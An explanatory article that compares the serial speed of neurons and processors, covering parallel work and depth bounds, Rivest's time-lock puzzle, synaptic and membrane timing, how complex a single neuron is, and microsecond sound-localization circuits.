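# Serial speed in brains and digital hardware

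## What it means for a brain or a machine to be fast

Serial speed is the rate at which a system carries out steps that each depend on the result of the one before. It differs from the total computing a system does per second, much of which may happen in parallel. Brains and digital computers differ on both counts. A brain has a very large number of slow parts, while the parts of a processor switch many millions of times faster. Neuroscientists, chip designers and people who think about digital minds have all compared brains with processors.

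Most neurons signal with an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond, while the clock of an ordinary processor ticks about three billion times a second, so some three million ticks fit inside one pulse. Yet a person who sees a drawing of a dog says "dog" in about half a second. *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production* (Jodzio, Piai and colleagues, 2023) lists average naming times of about 450 to 620 ms from six earlier experiments. In the paper's own experiment, volunteers who had practiced each picture and then named it six times took about 550 ms for one-syllable words and 600 ms for two-syllable words. These times are fast compared with those in *ERP topographic analyses from concept to articulation in word production studies*, which reports that young adults often need more than 600 ms and people in some other groups need well over a second.

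Jodzio and colleagues work from a model of picture naming that assumes a 600 ms response. In this model, the speaker recognizes the picture and settles on a concept in the first 200 ms, picks a word by about 275 ms, retrieves its sounds by 355 ms, arranges them into syllables by 455 ms and spends the rest of the time programming the muscles of speech. The shortest stage lasts 75 ms. In that time, a neuron with millisecond-long pulses can fire at most about 75 times, while a 3 GHz processor goes through more than 200 million clock cycles.

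### Neurons, transistors and clocks

A neuron is a cell that specializes in signaling. It collects input from other cells, and when that input pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, the brief pulse just described. The spike runs down a long fiber, the axon, toward other neurons. The axon meets the next cell at a junction called a synapse, where the spike usually releases a chemical that produces an electrical signal in the receiving cell.

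A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two. Engineers wire transistors together into circuits that add, compare and store numbers. Another circuit, the clock, produces a regular beat. On each beat, small stores called registers capture the results of one stage of processing and hold them as input for the next. The time between beats, called a clock cycle, must be at least as long as the slowest stage takes. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Performance Measures* (2017), a set of lecture slides on circuit design, one stage needs 20 ns (billionths of a second) and the next needs 25 ns, so the cycle must last at least 25 ns. A clock cycle is much longer than the switching time of one transistor because the signal has to pass through many transistors in sequence during each cycle.

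In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo compares the speed of the brain with that of a personal computer. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 spikes a second, and the fastest chemical synapse takes about 1 ms to pass on a signal. Luo therefore takes 1,000 basic operations a second as the brain's maximum, while noting exceptions such as neurons that connect electrically. A personal computer does about 10 billion additions a second, so Luo concludes that the brain is 10 million times slower.

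That ratio compares the output of a whole processor, 10 billion additions a second, with the limit for a single neuron, a thousand a second. A 3 GHz processor can reach that rate only by finishing more than three additions in every clock cycle, so several of its circuits must be adding at once. Luo puts the number of neurons in a human brain at about 100 billion. If each fired once a second, the brain would produce 100 billion spikes a second, ten times the computer's count of additions. Because a spike is not equivalent to an addition, this second ratio is no more reliable than the first.

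### Latency and throughput

Speed can mean latency or throughput. Latency is the time from the start of one operation to its result. Throughput is the number of operations a system completes per second, including those it does in parallel.

MIT OpenCourseWare explains the difference between latency and throughput with laundry. A washer takes 30 minutes and a dryer takes 60. Someone who finishes each load before starting the next gets a clean load every 90 minutes, and each load takes 90 minutes from start to finish. Someone who starts washing the next load while the last one is drying gets a clean load every 60 minutes, so throughput rises by half. But each washed load now has to wait for the slower dryer, so it takes 120 minutes from start to finish. Overlapping is much better for a hundred loads but slightly worse for one load needed soon.

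Adding a second dryer produces a finished load every 30 minutes and brings the latency back down to 90 minutes. Adding more machines cannot reduce the latency further. A laundromat with a thousand machines can wash a town's clothes in a day, but it still needs at least 90 minutes to return one shirt. Only a faster washer or dryer can shorten that time.

### Work, serial depth and the bound

Computer scientists who study parallel machines describe a computation with two numbers. Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2019), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, define the work, W, as the total number of instructions, and the depth, D, as the longest chain of instructions in which each depends on the one before. The second number is the serial depth. For a machine with P processors, where every instruction takes one unit of time, they relate both to the running time T:

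max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D

To put real seconds into this, let t be the time one serial step takes and let R be the number of operations the whole machine can complete per second. The lower limit becomes

T ≥ max(W/R, D × t)

where "max" means whichever of the two is larger. Neither half needs much proof. A machine that completes R operations a second cannot complete W of them in less than W/R seconds. And if D steps have to happen in order, with each taking t, the last one cannot finish before D × t, however much other hardware is standing by.

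A scheduler that never leaves a processor waiting while an instruction is ready to run finishes in at most W/P + D. *Work & Span*, a set of lecture notes from Utrecht University, points out that this is at most double the lower limit (the lower limit is the larger of W/P and D, and a sum of two numbers is never more than twice the larger). So in this simplified model, W and D determine the running time to within a factor of two. Real machines take additional time to move data.

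Adding a list of numbers illustrates the first term. One addition takes 1.5 ns, according to eshelman's *HPC-oriented Latency Numbers Every Programmer Should Know*. Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, so a single circuit that does them one after another needs about 1,500 ns. Circuits working in parallel can instead add the numbers in 512 pairs at once, then add the 512 results in 256 pairs, and so on, until one number is left after ten rounds. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the serial depth is only 10, so D × t is 15 ns.

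With eight adding circuits, W/R is 192 ns, and carrying out the rounds in order takes 195 ns. With 512 circuits, the sum takes ten rounds, or 15 ns, about a hundred times faster than with one circuit. Beyond 512 circuits, only faster addition would shorten the time.

Serial depth depends on the method used to solve a problem. Adding the same numbers one at a time to a running total takes 1,023 sequential steps and leaves 511 of the 512 circuits unused.

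Extra work can also shorten a chain of sequential steps. Blelloch and colleagues give the example of finding a place in a sorted list. The usual method compares the target with the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats, which takes 20 comparisons in a row for a million entries. Alternatively, one can cut the list into 1,000 blocks, compare the target with all the block boundaries at once, and then compare it with all the entries in the right block at once. This takes only two rounds but about 2,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many. It is faster only if one step can directly trigger a thousand others. If each step can trigger only two, spreading the target to a thousand comparisons takes about ten rounds each time, so the whole search takes about as long as the usual method.

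Nautilus estimates that an average mammalian neuron sends output to about 1,000 others and receives input from about as many, while a transistor has only three terminals. Luo illustrates parallel processing with a tennis player returning a serve of up to 160 miles an hour within a few hundred milliseconds. By the time the signal has crossed two or three synapses in the retina, separate circuits working in parallel have extracted the ball's location, direction and speed. Having many inputs also improves precision. If single neurons carry a value with an error of about 1 in 100, a cell that averages 100 independent ones reduces the error to about 1 in 1,000 in one step, because random errors shrink with the square root of the number averaged. This parallelism increases the work done in each step without making any synapse faster.

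### When only a shorter step helps

As far as anyone knows, some computations can't be sped up by doing parts of them in parallel. In 1999 the MIT cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle designed to take 35 years to solve. His slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019), introduce the idea with the question "Can two women have a baby in 4.5 months?"

The puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed large number. The trading firm Jane Street reproduces a toy version in *really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles*, with 253 as the divisor and ten squarings. Starting from 2, the results are 4, 16, 3 (because 16 × 16 is 256, which leaves 3), 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The real puzzle has a divisor 2,048 binary digits long and 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Each squaring needs the result of the one before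 it, so W and D are equal when counted in squarings.

The two solutions found in 2019 differed almost entirely in t. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, ran the chain on an ordinary Intel desktop processor. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives his time as three and a half years, and Rivest gives it as three years and three months, which works out to about 1.4 or 1.3 microseconds per squaring. A team led by the tech executive Simon Peffers finished in two months using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for one job. A message on the mailing list of GMP, the arithmetic library Fabrot used, gives that chip's speed as 70 ns per squaring, at which the full chain takes 65 days. A second identical chip would not have shortened the run, though it could have solved a second puzzle in the same two months.

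The FPGA designs gained their speed by using parallel hardware within each step. Squaring a number 2,048 digits long takes many small multiplications that can run at the same time. So t always depends on what one counts as a step. No design could overlap one squaring with the next. Chip designers often divide a circuit into more stages so that new inputs can enter before old ones have left, as with the overlapping laundry loads. Jane Street explains that its engineer avoided this in a later contest over a smaller version of the puzzle because, with only one chain to run, there was no second input to feed in, and every extra stage would have added a little delay.

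The length of the chain also depends on what the solver knows. The divisor is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who has them can shrink the exponent first and finish in a few thousand steps instead of 80 trillion. In the toy version, the primes are 11 and 23, and knowing them reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 144 without changing the answer, 71. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut without the primes, but they have not proved it. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026), which uses such chains to discourage fake online identities, still lists as an assumption that the steps must be done one after another.

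For a brain, the bound is most useful for working out the maximum number of serial steps from the response time. If a person answers in T seconds and each serial step takes t seconds, the answer needed at most T/t steps in a row, however many neurons took part. With 1 ms steps, a half-second answer could involve at most 500. The real limit is lower because a neural step takes longer than 1 ms, since the signal has to cross the synapse and the receiving cell has to build up to its own spike.

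### Timescales

The table below rounds each time to the nearest power of ten, which is precise enough for the comparison. The sources differ by more than their decimal places suggest. *Numbers Everyone Should Known from Dean 2009*, a list that the Google engineer Jeff Dean showed colleagues that year, gives 0.5 ns for a fetch from the nearest cache, a small store on the processor chip, while eshelman gives 1.5 ns. Dean gives 100 ns for main memory, which sits on separate chips. Processors have caches because main memory is so much slower. *About memory latency*, from the chip designer Arm, notes that a processor could run without caches, but much more slowly.

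| Event | Order of magnitude | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A transistor switches | 10⁻¹¹ s | about ten trillionths of a second |
| One clock cycle at 3 GHz | 10⁻⁹ s | a third of a nanosecond, rounded up |
| Fetch from the nearest cache | 10⁻⁹ s | about a nanosecond |
| Fetch from main memory | 10⁻⁷ s | about a hundred nanoseconds |
| A spike | 10⁻³ s | about a millisecond |
| A neural step | 10⁻² s | about ten milliseconds |
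| Pressing a button when a light comes on | 10⁻¹ s | about two tenths of a second |

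## How long one step takes in a neuron

A neural step takes about ten times as long as a spike. Most of that time goes into charging the receiving cell to the voltage at which it fires, and how long that takes depends on how much input arrives at once. The spike and the chemistry that carries its signal to the next cell take up little of the step.

### The spike and the gap after it

At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 mV below the outside. The threshold for firing is roughly 15 mV above this resting voltage. Once the voltage reaches the threshold, sodium channels in the membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises by about 100 mV in a fraction of a millisecond. Then the sodium channels close and temporarily cannot reopen, potassium ions flow out, and the voltage falls back.

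For about a millisecond, the locked channels prevent a second spike, however strong the input. Neuroscientists call this the refractory period. In its second part, which lasts a few milliseconds, the cell can fire again but needs stronger input than usual. The first millisecond sets Luo's ceiling of about 1,000 spikes a second.

The spike then travels from the cell body down the axon. *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites* (Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues, 2025) reports a speed of about 0.85 m/s in thin local fibers in rat and human tissue. At that speed, the spike covers 0.28 mm in a third of a millisecond. It travels many times faster in the insulated fibers that link distant areas.

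### Crossing the synapse

At the end of the axon, the spike opens another set of channels, which let in calcium. The calcium makes small packets of transmitter, the chemical messenger, fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty into the gap between the two cells. The transmitter drifts across and opens channels in the next cell. In 1965 Bernard Katz and Ricardo Miledi timed this sequence at the junction between nerve and muscle in the frog. The muscle's first response came at least about half a millisecond after the nerve's spike. The transmitter takes only a small part of that time to cross the narrow gap, and they attributed most of the delay to the release of the packets.

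Those recordings came from cool tissue, and release is faster in warm tissue. Sabatini and Regehr (1996), in *Timing of neurotransmission at fast synapses in the mammalian brain*, studied synapses in the rat cerebellum whose axon endings are too small for ordinary electrodes. They measured voltage and calcium in the endings optically while recording the current in the receiving cell. At room temperature, calcium enters mainly as the spike falls. At body temperature, the channels open fast enough that much of it enters while the spike is still rising, and the packets fuse only 60 millionths of a second later. The receiving cell's response starts 150 millionths of a second after the spike begins.

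Oláh and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of cells in cortex and found that about 1.1 ms passed between the peak of one cell's spike and the start of the other's response. This includes the time the signal took to travel along the axon and the dendrites, the branching fibers that collect a cell's input. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* reports that the whole step, from a spike in one cell to a spike in another, took an average of 1.4 ms at 36 °C and 1.8 ms at 30 °C, across 23 measurements. That is about as fast as a neural step gets, because one cell in each of these pairs had an unusually strong effect on the other.

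The current that the transmitter sets off takes time to rise and fall, and some currents are much slower than others. The figures below come from the computer model of a cortical cell used in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020). The time to peak follows from the two constants.

| Current | Rise constant | Decay constant | Time to peak |
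|---|---|---|---|
| Fast excitatory (AMPA receptors) | 0.3 ms | 3 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Inhibitory (GABA-A receptors) | 2 ms | 8 ms | 3.7 ms |
| Slow excitatory (NMDA receptors) | 2 ms | 70 ms | 7.3 ms |

The slow current lets a cell combine inputs that arrive tens of milliseconds apart. The NMDA receptors that carry it pass little current unless other inputs have already raised the voltage of the surrounding membrane.

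### Charging the cell to threshold

The simplest useful model of a neuron treats it as a leaky capacitor. The membrane stores charge, and it also lets charge leak away through a resistance R. Let V be the voltage above rest and I the input current. The membrane time constant, τ, is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. Then

τ dV/dt = RI − V

The input pushes V up toward RI, the level at which the leak balances the input, and V climbs more slowly the closer it gets. RI is a voltage, and it measures how hard the input drives the cell. If the cell starts from rest and the input is steady,

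V(t) = RI × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

so after one time constant V has covered 63% of the way. The cell fires when V reaches the threshold V_th. Putting V_th on the left and rearranging gives e^(−t/τ) = (RI − V_th)/RI, and taking logarithms gives the time to threshold:

t = τ ln(RI/(RI − V_th))

A neuron has no fixed step time like a processor's clock cycle, because the time it takes to reach threshold depends on the strength of its input. For example, a cell with a time constant of 15 ms and a threshold 15 mV above rest reaches threshold in about 21 ms (15 × ln 4) with a drive of 20 mV, and in about 4 ms (15 × ln(4/3)) with a drive of 60 mV. Tripling the drive makes the cell nearly five times as fast. At 16 mV the cell needs 42 ms, and at 15 mV or less it never fires.

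The 15 ms time constant is a round figure. Beniaguev and colleagues gave their own leaky neuron a time constant of 20 ms, and Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, call about 25 ms typical for the cortex. Since t is proportional to τ, a 25 ms constant turns the 21 ms and 4 ms above into 35 ms and 7 ms. In a busy brain, however, thousands of active synapses hold channels open, which lowers R and shortens τ. A real neuron also has long cables rather than a single patch of membrane. Charge that enters a long cable soon spreads along it, so the voltage where it enters settles faster, as Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*. In an infinitely long cable, that voltage reaches 84% of its final value after one time constant instead of 63%.

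### How often neurons fire

If the input stays on and the neuron takes 2 ms to recover after each spike, the same model gives about 44 spikes a second for the 20 mV drive and about 160 for the 60 mV drive. Cortical cells average far fewer because their input seldom stays above threshold for long.

In 2001 David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget for rodent gray matter, assuming an average firing rate of 4 spikes a second based on earlier recordings. In 2003 Peter Lennie instead estimated the firing rate in the human cortex from its energy use. He subtracted the energy needed for upkeep from the total and divided the rest by the energy each spike uses. The result was an average of about 0.16 spikes a second, or one spike per neuron every six seconds. This estimate depends on all his assumptions about energy use. Recordings, on the other hand, probably overestimate the average,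 since electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire.

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so about 26 million of them fire in any 10 ms at Lennie's rate, and 640 million at 4 spikes a second. At either rate, most cortical neurons do not fire during any one neural step.

Within a single patch of cortex, firing rates typically vary between neurons by a factor of 100 or more, with most cells below the mean and a small minority far above it. Certain inhibitory neurons in the cortex and relay cells in the hearing pathway can fire at several hundred hertz for short stretches. Some electric fish have neurons that fire close to a thousand times a second throughout the fish's life, setting the rhythm of the electric field around its body.

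A high firing rate shortens the time between spikes, but it doesn't by itself make a neural step short. Even when a cell fires at 500 Hz, its signal still has to cross a synapse, and the next cell has to charge up.

### Why a population responds sooner than one cell

The 21 ms in the example above is the time for a cell that starts from rest, which cells in a working brain rarely do. They receive constant excitatory and inhibitory input that nearly cancels, so each cell's voltage fluctuates below threshold and occasionally crosses it.

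If 1,000 such cells have voltages spread evenly over the 15 mV between rest and threshold, and all receive 20 mV of extra drive at once, about 90 of them fire within the first millisecond. With a time constant of 15 ms, the drive raises each voltage by about 1.3 mV in that time, which is enough to fire the cells already within 1.3 mV of threshold. The population's output therefore starts to follow its input within a millisecond or so, although a single cell starting from rest would need 20 ms to fire. In a real network, fewer cells are this close to threshold, so the first wave is smaller.

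For this to work, something has to hold the cells just below threshold. Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky showed theoretically that this requires no fine-tuning. In a large network with sparse but fairly strong connections, excitation and inhibition balance on their own, and the network responds to changes in its input much faster than any single cell can integrate.

The speed costs neurons. Which cells happen to be near threshold is a matter of chance and changes from moment to moment, so a quick signal lies in how many cells fire and no single one of them can carry it. The response also can't outrun the current that drives it, which for the fast excitatory receptors takes most of a millisecond to peak. (Some specialized circuits compare arrival times much more finely than that.)

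### Why the usual estimate is ten milliseconds

The usual estimate for one stage of cortical processing is about 10 ms. Transmission takes up only a small part of this. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* puts the synaptic delay at under half a millisecond, not counting the time a signal needs to travel down the dendrite and bring the cell to threshold. Oláh and colleagues' 1.1 ms covers everything up to the start of the response. The rest is the time a leaky neuron takes to reach threshold. With a drive of twice the threshold, it fires after τ × ln 2, which is a little over 10 ms for a time constant of 15 ms.

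This is partly a coincidence of round numbers. Strongly coupled pairs of cells complete the whole step in under 2 ms, and a population held near threshold can start to respond almost as fast, while weakly driven cells take 20 ms or more. But a stage of cortex usually involves more than one synapse in a row, since signals tend to enter an area in one layer of cells and leave it from another. The incoming spikes are also spread out in time. The first few are enough to detect a change, but it takes several more milliseconds for enough to arrive to identify what changed. The estimate also agrees with the times at which successive visual areas start to respond to a picture.

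A 10 ms stage is too short for a neuron to signal much by its spike count. Even a cell firing at 100 Hz, which is fast for cortex, produces only one spike in that time, so it can convey just whether it fired and roughly when.

If each step takes 10 ms, at most 50 neurons can fire one after another in the half-second it takes to name a picture. The actual limit is lower because moving the mouth takes up some of that time.

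### Whether one neuron is one step

So far we have treated a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, which makes a neural step a single addition with very many inputs. Cortical neurons can do more than this, and how much more affects what a chain of 50 of them could compute.

A standard test is exclusive-or, which requires responding when either of two inputs is on, but not when both are. A unit that only adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't do this, because turning on the second input only raises the total. An artificial network needs an intermediate layer of units (a "hidden layer") to do it. Yet Shapira and colleagues describe a kind of electrical pulse in the dendrites of human cortical cells that appears when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are.

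Beniaguev and colleagues, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, measured the complexity of a single neuron by the size of the smallest artificial network that could predict its output from its input. They used a detailed computer model of a large cell from layer 5 of the rat cortex, with its full tree of dendrites and a dozen types of ion channel. They fed random spikes into synapses all over the tree, recorded the output millisecond by millisecond, and trained the networks on this data.

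They first tried the method on a leaky neuron like the one above. A network with a single hidden unit, given the last 80 ms of input, matched it almost perfectly. The layer 5 cell was much harder to match. Fully connected networks failed at every depth and width the researchers tried. A temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 channels each worked. This kind of network applies the same weights at every moment and uses a window of past input.

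They scored the fit by AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect network scores 1, and the seven-layer network scored 0.991. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' institute, ELSC, gives the size as 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons for one real neuron.

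Nearly all of that depth came from the NMDA receptors. With them removed from the model, a single hidden layer of 128 units matched the cell just as well. When synapses close together on a branch fire at about the same time, these receptors make their combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. The current through the receptors lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the order in which the synapses fire also matters.

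Beniaguev and colleagues call seven layers an upper bound, since a smaller network may exist that their training failed to find, and they searched only two kinds of network. Their result therefore doesn't show that each neuron takes seven serial steps, or that a chain of 50 neurons amounts to 350 layers. In 2023, Spieler and colleagues found a smaller network, which keeps about 20 internal memories that fade at different speeds and updates them every millisecond through a single hidden layer. It fits the same simulated cell with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, or 8,000 in a version that first sums neighboring synapses on a branch, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network.

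Most of the original network's size, then, made up for its lack of memory, which a cell already has in its slowly changing voltages and currents. The new model still needed its hidden layer, and its fit was much worse without it. Counting the new model as one layer deep also overlooks that each millisecond's update starts from the result of the last, so over 25 ms it can run through 25 short steps in a row. The number of layers in a fitted network reflects how hard the cell's behavior is to copy with a given set of parts, and it is a poor guide to how many things happen one after another in the cell.

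*What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes a way to train the synapses of a simulated rat layer 5 cell, using a fitted network as a stand-in for the cell to work out which way to adjust each one. It reports that a single cell trained this way learned to classify images and sounds with high accuracy. The cell also learned to tell whether an odd or even number of ten inputs were on, a task that takes simple two-input circuits four rounds. However, a computer chose the strengths and positions of the synapses, and nobody knows whether living neurons can learn anything similar. ELSC does not establish how much of the available capacity the brain uses.

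Some evidence suggests that complex neurons are worth having. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) compared artificial networks with the same number of parameters, ranging from many simple neurons to fewer complex ones. The networks had to add pairs of spoken digits or predict the next character of Wikipedia text. On both tasks, the best network was between these extremes, and with more parameters the best network had both more neurons and more complex ones. When the number of parameters quadrupled, the best layer went from 512 neurons with 15 memories each to 1,024 with 25. The team found a similar optimum when it fixed the running time instead of the number of parameters.

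A complicated neuron does more work per step. Its branches operate in parallel during the same few milliseconds, so one neural step may do a computation that would take several layers of simple units. That can shorten the chain of neurons a task requires, but it doesn't shorten the step itself. The slow NMDA currents behind much of the complexity need tens of milliseconds to have their full effect.

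### How fast human neurons are

In the connected pairs of cortical neurons that Oláh and colleagues reconstructed, the delay was about 1.1 ms in both humans and rats, even though human neurons are larger. The shortest route from one cell body to the next averaged 0.40 mm in humans and 0.26 mm in rats.

Synaptic signals traveled about 26% faster in the human dendrites than in the rat dendrites (0.093 m/s against 0.074 m/s), but the human axons were no faster. Over the 0.13 mm of dendrite in the human pairs, the extra speed saves roughly a third of a millisecond. Wider dendrites account for some of it. In the researchers' models, most of the rest comes from the large basal tree of human cells, which draws off charge and makes the voltage settle sooner. Human neurons therefore take about as long as rat neurons despite being larger.

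Human neurons seem better than rat neurons at following rapid changes. Shapira and colleagues report that human cells from the upper layers of the cortex can track input that fluctuates up to 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 for rat cells. Each cell fires only occasionally, but many cells together can follow a fast signal. Human spikes rise more abruptly, so their timing matches the peaks in the input more closely.

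Human cells may also do more per step. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained the same three-layer network on models of 12 human and 12 rat cells and scored how badly it fitted them, rather than looking for a network big enough to match each cell. On their scale, where 0 stands for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9, human cells averaged 0.38 and rat cells 0.22. These scores correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.994 and 0.997, so the network fitted both kinds well, with about twice as much error for the human cells.

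Total dendrite area was the best single predictor of the score and explained 74% of the variation. Synapses also mattered, since the gap between the species narrowed but didn't close when the team gave every cell rat synapses. *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (Steigman, 2026) presents the published version as a possible explanation for human cognitive abilities. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from simulated cells under random input and includes no measure of what an animal or a person can do.

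After a burst of spikes, a synapse also responds more weakly to each new spike until it recovers. *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex* compares connected pairs of human and mouse cells and reports that the human synapses recover markedly faster, so they keep up better with a rapid train of spikes. The recordings come from tissue slices held at a fixed temperature and fixed levels of calcium and magnesium. In rodents, both temperature and these ion levels affect recovery. Nobody knows their exact values around the synapses of an awake, active person, so the speed of recovery there remains a guess.

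## How slow neurons keep time to microseconds

A spike lasts about a millisecond, yet people can tell that a sound reached one ear 10 µs (millionths of a second) before the other, the time sound takes to travel about 3.4 mm. This gap in arrival time, called the interaural time difference, is the main cue to whether a low-pitched sound comes from the left or the right. For a source directly to one side of a person, *Microseconds Matter* (Carr and MacLeod, 2010) gives a gap of about 600 µs, and *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons* gives about 750 µs. For a source nearly straight ahead, a 10 µs change in the gap corresponds to a shift of about one degree in the source's direction.

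Thavam (2018), in *Identification of the Smallest Perceivable Interaural Time Differences*, looked for the sound and test method that let people detect the smallest time differences between the ears. Half-second bursts of low-frequency noise worked best. Nine trained listeners needed a difference of 7.0 µs to answer correctly 75% of the time, and 52 untrained listeners needed 17.7 µs. Brughera, Dunai and Hartmann (2013), in *Human interaural time difference thresholds for sine tones*, tested four listeners with pure tones. The listeners did best between 700 and 1,000 Hz. Above that range their thresholds rose steeply, and just above 1,400 Hz they could not hear a time difference.

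### The barn owl's circuit

In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure these gaps using axons that delay a signal and cells that fire when two signals arrive together. In 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described such a circuit in the barn owl, which hunts by ear and can detect gaps of about 10 µs.

The circuit needs spikes that mark time precisely. The inner ear splits a sound into frequencies, and each fiber of the auditory nerve responds mainly to a narrow band of them. The fiber may skip cycles of the sound wave, but when it fires, it tends to do so at the same point in the cycle, which neuroscientists call phase locking. The length of the spike matters little here, because even a long pulse can begin at an exact moment. *Models optimized for real-world tasks* reports that artificial listeners need phase locking in their simulated nerve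 fibers to locate sounds by time difference.

The axons then add the delays. Carr and MacLeod estimate that spikes in this pathway travel at about 7 m/s in gerbils, so every 70 µm of axon adds about 10 µs. Axons can easily grow to lengths that differ by this much, which lets them produce delays too short for any neuron to time directly. In the owl, axons from the two ears run through a layer of brainstem cells in opposite directions. A cell near one edge gets the left ear's signal early and the right ear's late, and a cell near the other edge gets the reverse.

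Suppose a sound reaches the right ear 100 µs before the left. The two signals arrive together at the cell whose path from the right ear takes 100 µs longer than its path from the left, and that cell fires most. A cell whose paths differ by only 50 µs gets the signals 50 µs apart and fires less. The position of the most active cell gives the direction of the sound, so the rest of the brain can get the direction without measuring any times.

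All this depends on cells whose voltage decays quickly. With the 15 ms time constant of the cortical example, a cell would still hold 94% of its voltage 1 ms after an input, and its responses to successive cycles of a 1,000 Hz tone would overlap. Carr and MacLeod give time constants of 0.3 to 1.5 ms for coincidence cells. At 0.3 ms, less than 4% of the voltage is left after 1 ms. The time constant is so short because these cells have potassium channels that open at a slight rise in voltage and let the charge out. This leak also means that the same current produces a smaller voltage, so the cell needs strong input to fire.

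The cell must also distinguish between two signals from different ears and two from the same ear, which simple addition can't do. Inputs from the left and right ears land on separate dendrites, and the potassium channels drain off current that arrives out of step. As a result, the cell fires less when the two ears' inputs are out of step than when only one ear hears the sound.

### The dispute over mammals

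Mammals also have coincidence cells, in a part of the brainstem called the medial superior olive. It is much less clear whether they have Jeffress's map.

In 2001 McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer reported recordings from the midbrain, the next stage after the olive, in *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals*. The lower a cell's preferred frequency, the longer the time difference at which it responded most. Within each frequency band, responses peaked about an eighth of a cycle from zero, whereas a map would have cells for every direction. An eighth of a cycle at 500 Hz is 250 µs, well outside the roughly 130 µs that a gerbil's head can produce.

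A peak that far out puts the steep side of the cell's response curve over the directions straight ahead. Suppose the firing rate of a 500 Hz cell follows a cosine curve that falls to zero half a cycle from its peak. If the peak is at 250 µs, moving the sound 10 µs from straight ahead changes the rate by about 1.3%, compared with only 0.025% for a cell with its peak straight ahead. Cells on the other side of the brain have mirror-image curves, so their rates change by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the brain could read the sound's direction from the balance between the two hemispheres.

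That balance has to be detectable despite the randomness of firing. If spike counts vary by about their square root, as counts of independent random events do, the 2.6% difference between the sides is as large as its own random variation once each side has fired about 3,000 spikes. Sixty cells a side, each firing 100 times a second, would produce that many during one of Thavam's half-second sounds.

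A 2002 study also raised doubts about whether the delays come from extra lengths of axon. *Precise inhibition is essential for microsecond interaural time difference coding*, by Brand, Behrend and colleagues, reports recordings from the olive of the Mongolian gerbil, which receives both excitatory and inhibitory signals. The team blocked the inhibition with strychnine, which acts on the receptors for the transmitter glycine. According to Physics Today's *Inhibition in the Brain Plays a Key Role in Sound Localization* (2002), one cell normally responded most when sound reached the opposite ear 200 µs before the ear on the cell's own side. With the inhibition blocked, that peak moved toward zero, and four other cells shifted in a similar way. The inhibitory signal from the opposite ear travels through thicker, faster axons and probably arrives just before the excitation, which would delay the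 cell's response without any extra length of axon.

Five cells are a small sample, and defenders of Jeffress had counterarguments. Shigeyuki Kuwada pointed out to Physics Today that in most other mammals, especially those with larger heads, the peaks do fall within the natural range. Douglas Fitzpatrick and coworkers had shown in a model that inhibition could produce the long delays of a Jeffress map when the axons supply only short ones. McAlpine replied that most of the earlier studies had not checked how the peaks varied with frequency.

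Later evidence has weakened the simple version of the map in mammals. If an axon's length sets a cell's preferred delay, the delay should be the same at every frequency. *Neural tuning matches frequency-dependent time differences between the ears* describes a cell in a cat's midbrain that preferred a delay of 345 µs at 600 Hz but 158 µs at 900 Hz. However, *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* notes that preferred delays are spread more evenly in cats than in gerbils and guinea pigs. *The Neural Code for Auditory Space Depends on Sound Frequency* may reconcile these findings, because it argues that the most efficient code depends on head size and sound frequency. A map is efficient when response curves are narrow compared with the range of delays the head produces, which is more likely with large heads and high frequencies.

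Human evidence is indirect and mixed. Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley (2019), in *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity*, found that people hear soft sounds closer to the middle than loud ones, which a comparison of firing rates predicts and a map does not. Encke and Dietz (2022), in *A hemispheric two-channel code accounts for binaural unmasking in humans*, tested the two-hemisphere idea on a related skill, detecting tones in noise with two ears. Their model explained 98% of the variation across eight older studies when fitted to each study separately, and 93% with one set of parameters for all.

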